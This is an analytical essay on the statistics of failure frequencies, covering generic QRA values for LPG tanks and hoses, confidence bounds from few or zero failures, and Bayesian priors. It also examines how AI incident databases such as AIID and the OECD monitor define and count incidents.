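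Rounding removes only part of the problem. A hose value of 4 per million hours looks rough, but readers will still assume it rules out 1 or 20, which the documents behind it don't justify. DNV's guideline added the 4 ruptures to the 40 leaks to get 44, but the second digit depends entirely on an assumed ratio.

A single value also hides disagreement between sources. HSE's literature list for refrigerated tanks includes a paper that gives catastrophic failure rates from 0.1 to 8,800 cpm for refrigerated and general-purpose liquid tanks. Both *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* and Pasman therefore recommended calculating confidence intervals to show how far the true frequency might lie from the published one.

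RIVM uses the term *schijnprecisie* (false precision) in its own decisions. While preparing a method for calculating where broken wind turbine blades might land, it left out the force of the wind on the blade because including it would have complicated the model and changed the results only slightly. The same reasoning applies to a whole risk assessment. If the failure frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten, refining the gas cloud model by a few per cent does little to improve the answer.

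### The case for uniform values

Regulators have a good reason to prescribe a single failure frequency even if they know it is a poor estimate. Published values differ by orders of magnitude, so if permit applicants could choose among them, a company could make almost any site look acceptable, and the authority would have to dispute the choice in every case. If everyone uses the same value, similar sites with similar surroundings receive the same answer. Bragatto and colleagues accept that authorities have to make this trade-off to reach uniform decisions, but they want the prescribed values to be cautious.

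The Netherlands applies the principle to software as well. RIVM's *Consequentieonderzoek Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (2024) notes that Safeti-NL is the prescribed program. When RIVM asked users in 2026 whether it should also become the standard for wind turbines, those present favoured including the new module, expecting more uniform results that were easier to check. Authorities would use Safeti-NL for their own checks anyway, so a developer who had used another method would face a dispute whenever the results differed.

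Results can be compared between sites with the same kinds of equipment, because an error in a frequency affects all of those sites about equally. But comparing different kinds of equipment works only if all the frequencies are wrong by the same factor, and the Dutch and British values show that they cannot be.

For a site with one pressure vessel and 20 metres of pipe 600 mm wide, the Dutch frequencies give 2 cpm for a complete rupture of the pipe (0.1 cpm per metre) and 1 cpm for losing the vessel's whole contents. HSE's frequencies give 0.8 cpm for the pipe (0.04 cpm per metre) and 2 cpm for the vessel. A Dutch assessor would therefore expect the pipe to fail twice as often as the vessel, but a British assessor would expect it to fail less than half as often. At least one of them would be directing attention to the wrong equipment, even though both had followed their national rules.

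The law also sets an absolute limit, allowing houses near a site only where its risk is no higher than 1 cpm. If a failure frequency is too low, houses will be allowed too close to every site of that type by a similar margin, so comparing the sites with one another will not reveal the error.

Critics also object that generic values do little to improve safety. Bellamy and colleagues note that the frequencies generally have no quantified link to the causes of failure and no clear statement of the conditions they apply to. A company that inspects its pipes twice as often probably has fewer leaks, but a fixed frequency doesn't reflect this. HSE's specialists can account for such differences when they adjust a value for a particular site, but they record their reasons in confidential advice notes, so the adjusted values are more realistic but somewhat less transparent.

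Uniform failure frequencies are defensible as a way to treat similar applicants alike, but they are a much weaker basis for deciding how far houses should be from a hazardous site or which equipment most needs protection.

### Revisions up to 2026

HSE has revised its values one type of equipment at a time. In 2001 it derived new frequencies for large tanks at atmospheric pressure from historical failures. In 2008 it derived those for smaller tanks from fault trees, which are diagrams used to calculate the chance of a failure from the chances of its causes. Flanders issued its own handbook in 2009, but Bragatto and colleagues found it similar in content to the Purple Book.

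In 2010, Britain and the Netherlands began a more ambitious joint investigation into whether they could replace the old frequencies with new counts. Bellamy and colleagues describe the existing values as "out of date and with uncertain origins". They analysed 998 British accidents and 63 Dutch ones, and tried to count the equipment at 12 British and 20 Dutch sites.

The team found enough information to count failures, but counting the equipment was harder. The safety reports that companies must submit to the authorities gave a reasonable picture of pressure vessels in Britain, but the Dutch reports proved unreliable when the team checked them against other sources. Hardly any reports gave pipe lengths. The team also searched satellite images on Google Earth, which worked well for large spherical tanks but gave only a rough estimate for pipes and didn't show equipment indoors. They proposed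 building a database in stages over about ten years, with companies supplying data directly, as offshore operators do in Britain.

Yet in March 2026 RIVM still described the Dutch frequencies for loading and unloading as outdated figures from the COVO study. It had commissioned a new model from John Spouge, formerly of DNV and now at Amber Safety Consulting, and tested it on road tankers that deliver LPG to filling stations. *De kans op verladingsincidenten bij bevoorrading van LPG-tankstations* (Van der Linden, Kooi and Uijt de Haag, 2026) reports the results.

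Unlike the old hose value, the new estimates are based on counts of both incidents and deliveries. The incidents come from a database kept by the American regulator for transporting hazardous materials and cover 2000 to 2024. The delivery counts come from surveys of American freight over the same period. RIVM also made a second estimate of the frequencies by analysing 42 of the incidents separately. The figures below are per million half-hour deliveries.

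| Event | Current Dutch rule | New estimates | Proposed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture | 0.2 | 0.52 to 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Leak | 20 | about 1 | 1 |

The data thus put ruptures at three to eight times the current value, but RIVM proposes to leave that value unchanged. It considers Dutch equipment and procedures safer than American ones, which include deliveries to small companies, and could not fully correct for the difference. It therefore treats the new estimates as upper bounds, which can justify lowering a frequency but not raising it.

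The argument is consistent, but it depends on how much safer Dutch deliveries are, and RIVM has no count that shows this. A leak affects people no more than 10 to 15 metres away, so lowering its frequency rarely changes the safety distance. A hose rupture, however, is one of the two main contributors to that distance at stations that sell up to about 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year. The leak frequency was changed using counted data, but the rupture frequency, which has more effect on planning, was kept on the basis of judgement. Van der Linden and colleagues put the total uncertainty in the frequencies at a factor of ten or more between the lower and upper bounds.

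The old general value for hose ruptures, though untraceable, may have been about right, at least for LPG. It is 4 per million hours, or 2 per million half-hour deliveries, which is somewhat above the new estimates. The current rule for LPG stations reduces this value to a tenth. The old assumption that leaks are ten times as frequent as ruptures was less accurate, since the two are about equally frequent in the new estimates.

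RIVM can propose changes, but the ministry responsible for the rules has to adopt them. RIVM's next subject, in 2026, is pipelines that carry chemicals. New values for these may also affect the failure frequencies for hydrogen pipelines, which derive partly from those for chemical pipelines. RIVM will start research on tanks at atmospheric pressure only after it has finished with loading and unloading.

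## What can be concluded from few failures, or none?

A published frequency for a rare failure may be based on two or three events, or on an expert's view of a record that contains none. Even a perfectly kept record of this kind fits a wide range of true frequencies. Statisticians can calculate that range, and the same calculation shows how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim that failures are rare.

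### The Poisson model

Let λ be the failure frequency and *T* the exposure. The expected number of failures is then μ = λ × *T*. The actual number varies by chance, and the usual model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *n* failures:

P(n) = μ^n × e^(−μ) / n!

Here n! stands for 1 × 2 × … × n, and 0! equals 1. If an operator averages three leaks a year, the probability of exactly three in a given year is only 22%. There is a 5% chance of none and an 8% chance of six or more, so one year with no leaks, or with twice the average number, is weak evidence that anything has changed.

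The model assumes that λ stays constant throughout the exposure. Leaks from offshore flanges became much rarer after the 1990s, so no single λ describes their whole record. The model also assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the probability of another. Ten leaks from a single faulty batch of gaskets are weaker evidence about gaskets in general than ten unrelated leaks.

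In practice the analyst knows *n* and wants λ. Suppose the record contains ten failures. If the expected number were 4.8, ten or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 18.4, ten or fewer would occur equally often. The range from 4.8 to 18.4 is the 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the model's assumptions hold.

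| Failures on record | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the frequency. The ratio between the limits doesn't change, so ten failures in a million vessel-years leave the same relative uncertainty as ten in a thousand.

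For Bain's two recent leaks from the largest offshore flanges, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 43 cpm, which includes all three of his estimates (12, 23 and 39 cpm). The European gas companies' figure of one Significant incident per 77,000 years is based on three incidents, so the true rate could be anywhere from one per 27,000 years to one per 380,000 years.

These intervals account only for chance, not for failures that nobody reported.

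### When the record contains no failures

Dividing zero failures by the exposure gives a frequency of zero, which is rarely believable. STAT COE's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* (2017), a guide for American defence testing, describes the same difficulty with the mean time between failures. Testers usually estimate it by dividing operating time by the number of failures, which is impossible when there are none.

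They can still calculate an upper bound. For *n* = 0 the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−λT), the probability of a record without failures. The 95% bound is the value of λ at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = 3.0 and λ = 3/T.

After 1,000 vessel-years without a failure, the bound is 0.003 a year. If the frequency were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper limit as 3/*n* for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a certain complication can therefore rule out only a risk above 5%.

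The bound is 2.3/*T* at 90% confidence and 0.7/*T* at 50%. The 1983 survey of British tanks for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) covered 280,000 vessel-years without a failure, and HSE (2017) gives the resulting rate as less than 2.5 cpm. HSE does not name a confidence level, but 2.5 cpm equals 0.7 divided by 280,000, so it appears to be a 50% bound. The 95% bound would be 11 cpm.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts combine upper bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. If a machine with ten parts has run for 1,000 years without any part failing, each part has an upper bound of 0.003 failures a year, and the ten bounds add up to 0.03. But the machine as a whole has also run for 1,000 years without a failure, so its own bound is 0.003, and the sum is ten times too high. A QRA is largely a sum of this kind.

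### The search for a burst LPG tank

O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004) made the most ambitious attempt to use a record without failures in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure of Pressurised LPG Storage Vessels*. They investigated how often LPG storage tanks burst "cold", which happens when a manufacturing defect in the steel grows into a brittle crack and the tank breaks apart during normal operation. Most published rates were around 1 cpm and dated from the 1980s or earlier. The oil company BP helped fund the study and gave technical advice.

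The team searched ten accident databases, whose reported totals added up to more than 50,000 events. Many events appeared more than once, so the number of separate events was probably closer to 20,000. One database yielded 32 possible cases, but the team ruled them all out after closer examination. Four candidates remained across all ten databases.

| Candidate | Why the team set it aside |
|---|---|
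| Carbon dioxide tank, Britain, 1986 | Ran at −30°C or below, where ordinary steel becomes brittle; carbon dioxide can also corrode steel |
| Propane tank, Japan, 1962 | Not pressurized; hydrogen sulphide in the propane had helped a crack to grow in a weld |
| Ethene drum, United States, 1984 | A badly designed vent line let the pressure rise far too high, and the steel tore |
| Natural gas liquids vessel, United States, 1984 | Corrosion products jammed the relief valve, and the vessel burst from excess pressure at −23°C |

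O'Donnell and colleagues accepted none of the four, but they could not conclusively reject the British case. They therefore calculated every rate twice, once with no failures and once with one.

For the exposure they used industry figures, which put the world's LPG tanks at about 50 million in 2000. Almost all were small. Those holding more than 6,600 kg had accumulated 0.36 million vessel-years in North America, 1.2 million in western and central Europe and 1.8 million elsewhere, or 3.36 million in total. With no failures, the upper bound is

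3 ÷ 3,360,000 vessel-years = 0.0000009 a year, or 0.9 cpm.

The smaller tanks had about 680 million vessel-years, which gives a bound of 0.0044 cpm. If the doubtful British case counts as a failure of a large tank, the estimate for large tanks is 0.3 cpm, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 1.7 cpm. Counting that one accident nearly doubles the upper limit.

O'Donnell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large tanks fail at a rate of no more than 0.1 cpm. The count alone cannot support this, because a 95% bound of 0.1 cpm would require 30 million vessel-years without a failure, about nine times as many as large tanks had accumulated. Their conclusion also depends on a computer model of how cracks grow.

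The model draws defects and steel properties at random and checks whether a defect would reach the size at which the tank breaks. The team ran 10 million simulations for each of three real tanks. For a large tank in Scotland at −10°C, 7,003 simulations ended in failure. But manufacturers test each new tank by filling it with water at well above its design pressure, and this test would have broken all but 58 of the failing tanks before they entered service. The test also squeezes the metal at the tips of the surviving cracks, which makes the cracks harder to extend. When the team allowed for this, five failures remained. After accounting for the number of defects in a tank and spreading the probability over an average age of 15 years, the team obtained 0.1 cpm or less for large tanks and about 0.001 cpm for small ones.

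This agreement between count and model is useful evidence about cold failures in normal operation, but weaker evidence about tanks as people run them. Raising the pressure to the safety valve's setting increases the calculated failure rate about a hundredfold, and the team relied on "anecdotal information" that tanks reach this pressure too rarely to matter. The model also leaves out fire, impact and external corrosion.

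### Disagreement over relevant experience

Nussey, whose 2006 review defended HSE's value of 2 cpm, replied that the low estimate depends on which experience and which failures are counted as relevant. If only a third of the experience applies, or if failures from external causes count, the estimate rises to about 1 cpm or more.

A third of 3.36 million vessel-years is 1.12 million. For that exposure, the estimate is 0.9 cpm with the one doubtful failure included, and the upper bound with no failures is 2.7 cpm, which is above HSE's value of 2 cpm. HSE attributes 1 cpm of this to external hazards such as vehicle impacts and earthquakes. The remaining 1 cpm, for all other causes, is close to the upper bound of 0.9 cpm that O'Donnell and colleagues calculated from the count.

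The count therefore does not refute HSE's figure. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a regulator should use a value near the top of the plausible range or the much lower value supported by the crack model. Nussey's objection about relevance is reasonable for large tanks, because most of the experience came from outside Europe and O'Donnell and colleagues could not rule out an unreported burst in earlier decades. They thought an unreported burst was unlikely, because such an accident would attract attention and most of the experience was recent.

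Italian data show how much the definition of failure matters. Bragatto and colleagues found ten major failures in a decade among 1.6 million LPG tanks of up to 13 cubic metres, roughly the same size class as the small tanks in the worldwide count. That is 16 million tank-years, and

10 failures ÷ 16,000,000 tank-years = 0.62 cpm.

The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.15 cpm. Even its lower end is nearly 70 times the upper bound of 0.0044 cpm for small tanks worldwide, so chance cannot explain the difference. Different definitions probably explain much of it. The Italian figure covers major failures in which the contents escaped, whereas O'Donnell and colleagues counted only tanks that broke apart in normal operation because of a defect. A corroded tank with a large hole could therefore be included in the Italian figure but not in theirs. Bragatto and colleagues also describe their figure as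 provisional and say that these simple, standardized tanks are probably more reliable than other pressure equipment.

How much the dispute matters depends on the site. HSE uses a separate frequency of 10 cpm for LPG tank explosions caused by fire heating the tank. Lowering the cold failure rate from 2 to 0.1 cpm would therefore reduce the combined frequency only from 12 to 10.1 cpm. For a completely buried tank, however, HSE sets the fire-related frequency to zero. Cold failure is then the only cause of the whole tank bursting in the calculation, and the same revision would cut the frequency by a factor of 20.

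### Adding earlier knowledge to the record

An upper bound does not account for what engineers knew before they opened the record. Semkow (2023) studied zero counts under the Poisson model, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, and argues for Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, a probability distribution for the analyst's initial beliefs about λ, and use the record to update it.

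For failure frequencies the usual prior is a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ),

and its mean is α/β. The Poisson probability of *n* failures in exposure *T* is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with α + *n* in place of α and β + *T* in place of β. The updated estimate is its mean:

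(α + n) / (β + T).

The analyst can therefore treat the prior as an imaginary record of α failures in an exposure of β, and add the real record to it.

Suppose the prior for large LPG tanks is worth one failure in 500,000 vessel-years. Its mean is 2 cpm, the same as HSE's value. Updating it with the 3.36 million vessel-years without a failure gives

(1 + 0) ÷ (500,000 + 3,360,000) = 0.00000026, or 0.26 cpm.

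The real record has almost seven times the exposure of the prior, so it largely determines the answer. With less exposure, the prior dominates, as the table shows. The table's last column uses a stronger prior with the same mean, equivalent to ten failures in 5 million vessel-years.

| Vessel-years without a failure | 95% bound from the record alone | Estimate with the weaker prior | Estimate with the stronger prior |
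|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 600 cpm | 1.98 cpm | 2.00 cpm |
| 50,000 | 60 cpm | 1.8 cpm | 1.98 cpm |
| 500,000 | 6 cpm | 1.0 cpm | 1.8 cpm |
| 3,360,000 | 0.9 cpm | 0.26 cpm | 1.2 cpm |

After 5,000 vessel-years, almost all of the estimate's apparent precision comes from the prior. Even if the true rate were 20 cpm, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no failures in that time. A reader who sees only "1.98 cpm, updated with operating data" could easily think that the data had confirmed the original figure.

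A prior can also outweigh a failure that did happen. In a worked example from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the real record contains one failure. The prior is equivalent to 5.44 failures over about 15 times as much time in service. The record alone would give a rate of 1.9 failures per million units of time, while the prior has a mean of 0.70. Combining them gives 0.78, so the observed failure barely changes the prior estimate.

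More data will eventually overcome any such prior, but a record without failures can correct only a prior that is too high. HSE's reading list for LPG tanks includes values from 0.027 cpm, a 1994 estimate for European tanks, to 95 cpm, an American figure for pressure vessels in general. If each is the mean of a prior worth one failure, the 3.36 million vessel-years reduce the 95 cpm to 0.30 cpm, but the 0.027 cpm only to 0.025 cpm. If the lower prior was far too optimistic, an analyst could not discover this until failures occurred.

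Some statisticians try to avoid the choice with a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to add as little information as possible. The estimates from these priors differ most when there are no failures. In that case, a prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely gives an estimate of 1/*T*, or 0.30 cpm for the large tanks. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives half that. Semkow compared several noninformative priors and prefers one based on maximum entropy, which had the smallest bias and the lowest risk of error in his analysis.

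Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend the opposite approach in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They argue that analysts should put all the information they have into the prior, because noninformative priors can produce conflicting results and deliberately cautious values may lead to worse decisions. For example, an exaggerated failure rate for one component can lead an operator to spend money there instead of on a more dangerous one. Their argument is persuasive where engineers have relevant experience, as with steel tanks, but it is less helpful for a new technology, where experts may have little relevant knowledge and the record may be too short to correct their errors.

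### How much operation a claim requires

The zero-event bound also works in reverse. To support a claimed maximum frequency at 95% confidence, divide 3 by that frequency. For a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 years,

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 system-years without a failure.

A thousand systems would have to run for 30 years each without a failure. If one failed in that time, supporting the claim would take a total of about 47,000 system-years without a second failure.

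Engineers can plan a test on this basis. *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, a guide for safety equipment in nuclear reactors, explains how to choose the length of a test that components pass only if none fails. It uses a gamma prior, which can shorten the test. With a prior worth one failure in 10,000 system-years, the 1-in-10,000 claim would need 20,000 further system-years instead of 30,000. The shorter test is justified only if the earlier evidence is as good as 10,000 system-years of actual operation.

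Running more systems at once also shortens the wait, and 30,000 of them could finish in a year. But the calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, and 30,000 copies of the same AI model may all share a fault.

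## What do the public AI incident databases count?

Public incident databases are the obvious source for *n*, the number of AI failures on record. An entry may describe a single car crash, a disinformation campaign that lasted for years, or a general pattern with no particular victim, so anyone who wants to use the entries as *n* first has to find out what they represent.

### Three databases

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that he started AIID in 2018 because companies had no shared record of AI failures and kept repeating them. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which he helped to found, now runs it. Anyone can submit an article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also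 use keyword alerts.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in AIID as of May 2024. If one of them stopped submitting, fewer incidents could be recorded even if AI had not changed.

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to identify incidents and hazards in news coverage. An expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Large language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

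AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. As with AIID, anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication.

| Database | Source of entries | Who decides what enters | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Articles from contributors | Human editors | 1,460 incidents (2026) |
| OECD AIM | Groups of news articles | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |
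| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Human reviewers | 905 incidents (May 2024) |

AIM lists six times as many incidents as AIID, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw largely on the same sources. AIID and AIAAIC also overlap, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents by May 2024.

A database's identification numbers can overstate how many incidents it holds. AIAAIC held 905 incidents in May 2024, but some of its entries from early that year have identification numbers above 1,400. The repository also covers controversies, which may explain the gap.

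### Incidents and reports

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), an incident is an event, and a report is one article or other document about it. In October 2025 the database averaged about 4.4 reports per incident. By 14 May 2026 it had 6,173 reports (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

The number of reports depends heavily on press coverage. A fatal crash covered by 40 newspapers could add 40 reports, while a loan wrongly refused by an algorithm may add none. Using reports as *n* would inflate the incident count more than fourfold on average, and most of all for the most publicized events.

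Sources also give different numbers of reports. Mengesha and colleagues worked with a copy of AIID that had 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, over 600 more reports than McGregor gives. AIID also keeps reports about risks that do not qualify as incidents, so the two totals may count different sets of reports.

AIM has no comparable editorial step for grouping later coverage with the original event. The OECD interprets AIM's entries cautiously. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts them into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage over time. This is a reasonable use of the data, but a theme's share can grow simply because newspapers have lost interest in the others.

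### What qualifies as an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. According to its editorial guide, editors record public allegations and do not independently check every factual claim. The count can therefore include false allegations, and it omits unreported events.

The OECD uses "incident" only when AI has directly or indirectly led to harm. This can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of certain rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

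AIID has a separate category for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls this an "issue". One example is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

| What happened | AIID | OECD AIM |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused harm | Incident | Incident |
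| AI nearly caused harm | Incident | Hazard |
| AI could cause harm later | Issue | Hazard |

Neither AIM total therefore matches AIID's incident category. The 9,218 incidents leave out near harm, which AIID includes. Adding the hazards gives 14,530 entries, but these also include warnings that AIID would file as issues. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to align AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but AIID would still count near harm as an incident, while the OECD would count it as a hazard.

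An analyst could instead remove near harms from AIID if every entry were labeled as harm or near harm. A classification scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes this distinction, but by 2024 annotators had applied it to only 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents.

AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so events that stay private are not incidents under its definition. The repository's entries include OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 and scientific journals' publication of papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene conclude that the journal case does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and that whether the YouTube case counts depends on the definition used.

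AIID's rules also change over time. Its *Defining an “AI Incident”* contrasts aviation's clear definitions with AIID's "adaptive criteria", which grow as editors settle difficult cases. McGregor confirms that the editors are still refining them in 2026. This is sensible for a new technology, but part of any rise or fall in the count could come from a change in the rules.

### One event in three databases

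AIID's Incident 8 concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Paeth and colleagues use it as an example of near harm, meaning the cars would have caused harm under slightly different circumstances. AIID counts it as one incident, but the record may cover several red lights, since its title refers to "cars" in the plural.

Under the OECD's definitions, the same behaviour would be a hazard because it did not cause harm. AIM might list it twice, because its software processes news in a rolling four-day window and can treat articles published further apart as separate events.

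It is less clear whether AIAAIC's definition covers a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone. That is hardly an emergency or a crisis, but the repository also accepts controversies, and a public dispute over Uber's cars could qualify as one.

This case would therefore count as one incident in AIID, none in AIM, and possibly one in AIAAIC. If a car had hit a pedestrian, the accident would count as an incident under all three definitions. But AIM could still record the accident, a lawsuit months later and the settlement as three entries.

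### Where one incident ends and another begins

Many AI failures have no specific place or date, so they are harder to tell apart than flange leaks, which have both. Paeth and colleagues describe how this complicates the editors' work.

Incidents are hard to count when the same system fails repeatedly in the same way. AIID has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, but also a single entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Journalists and investigators often group such crashes without giving enough detail for an editor to separate them.

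Chatbots and translation programs can repeat the same failure many times. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the "variant", an incident that involves the same AI system and causes as one already on record and results in similar harm. If a translation program produces the same sexist sentence for a million people, AIID could list one incident and attach further examples as variants.

This suits a database intended to prevent failures from recurring, because engineers need to fix the fault only once. But a failure frequency has to include every occurrence. Counting only the parent incident would be like recording a defective type of gasket once, however many flanges it caused to leak. The count would measure how many different failures people have noticed, not how often systems fail.

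Other harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, and the end of the harm is just as hard to date because many children went into foster care. AIID records the whole scandal as one incident, but one incident per family would be equally defensible. Any annual count would also depend on which year the editors assigned to the scandal.

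Disinformation raises the same problem. AIID has one incident for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and another for a long Russian campaign to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Each adds one to the total, although the campaign contains many separate acts.

Some entries have no identifiable victim. One concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues argue that this may harm society even if no one can identify a person it harmed. This is a reasonable argument for recording it, but the entry doesn't describe an event that can be counted.

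Editors may also be unable to establish whether the AI caused the harm, which requires knowing that the harm would not have happened without it. News reports rarely contain enough evidence to show this, and even the company may lack the necessary logs. One AIID classification scheme labels technical findings as either "known" or "potential". If it covered every incident, analysts could count the known cases for a low estimate and add the potential cases for a high one, but by 2024 it covered only 188 incidents.

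Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot conversations about self-harm shows how much these problems can affect a count. For 2025 they found 77 matching entries in AIM, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. AIID's 12 matching entries consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests and three general accounts. AIM had about six times as many matches as AIID but half as many individual cases, though the comparison is rough because they filtered the two databases differently.

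The duplicates also distort the trend. AIM's matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the number of individual cases rose from one to three.

### How well classifiers agree

If two people disagree about which entries match a question, they may obtain different values for *n* from the same database. Mengesha and colleagues measured this using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

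κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater marks 10% of entries as matches and they agree on 90% of all entries. They would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of entries, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

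The team asked three people to judge AIID entries about injury or damage from self-driving vehicles, and four to judge entries about chatbots. They gave the same entries to a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows the average kappa.

| Judgement | Between humans | Between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: subject matches | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving vehicles: harm matches | 0.80 | 0.51 |
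| Self-driving vehicles: both match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject matches | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: harm matches | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another about whether an entry matched in full. Mengesha and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because they had few raters and ran the model once. In one case the model and a rater agreed perfectly, and they suspect that the rater's answers may not have been independent.

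The human scores are arguably more important, because a better language model can't remove disagreement between people if the question or the entry is ambiguous. Injury and damage from self-driving vehicles are among the most concrete AI harms, yet people's agreement on which entries described them had a kappa of only 0.56.

The test also covered only entries that AIID's editors had already accepted, so it did not measure how accurately AIM's models separate incidents from hazards and unrelated news. AIID has its own language-model tool that sorts accepted incidents into categories and stores a short reason for each decision. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

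### Defining the question before counting

The framework that Mengesha and colleagues proposed in 2026 leaves the databases as they are and standardizes the question that an analyst asks of them. Each question has four parts, which form the acronym SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk, such as conversations between American users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to harm, such as a user seeking support with suicidal thoughts.
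- **Risk event:** the harm to count, such as a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.
- **Timeframe:** the period, such as a calendar year.

A language model checks whether each entry matches the subject and the risk event. It also estimates how many harms the entry describes, so that an article about hundreds of cases does not count as a single case. The procedure does not infer a trend from the database if either period has fewer than three full matches.

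The analyst then looks for better evidence of harm and exposure and compares the two trends. The case is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both grow, "mitigating" if exposure grows but harm per use shrinks, "concentrating" if exposure shrinks but harm per use grows, and "receding" if both shrink. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the case remains unclassifiable.

Requiring a precise question is an improvement because it lets two analysts see whether they are counting the same thing. But the databases may contribute little to the answer, as the self-harm case shows. AIID had only two full matches for 2024, too few for a trend under the procedure's own rule. The team instead estimated the harm mainly from figures published by OpenAI, which implied about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Under the framework, the team classified the case as "mitigating"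 based on company data and used the incident records mostly as background.

### What new standards would change

The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework, a list of 29 pieces of information that an incident report should contain. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning it into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, with a target date of October 2027. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 elements, including ones on the AI system, the harm and the analysis of the incident.

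Agarwal and Nene found that AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: an identification number, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. AIID had no field for country or economic sector, while AIAAIC had none for the people harmed. If both databases used the same fields, analysts could find duplicates more easily and select, for example, all injuries in healthcare.

The draft does not specify who must report an incident, when, or to whom. Two countries using identical forms could therefore get very different counts if one recorded every complaint and the other recorded only deaths.

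Garris presented the draft at a workshop held by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on 14 May 2026. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* that incidents be divided into two categories: attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. NIST plans guidance on responding to each category of incident, which is a different task from counting them.

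These categories could overlap. Raunak and Cihon list the use of a model to help create a bioweapon as misuse. McGregor argued at the same workshop that if a company's model is supposed to refuse a request and does not, the case is a security incident. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions could therefore appear in either category or both.

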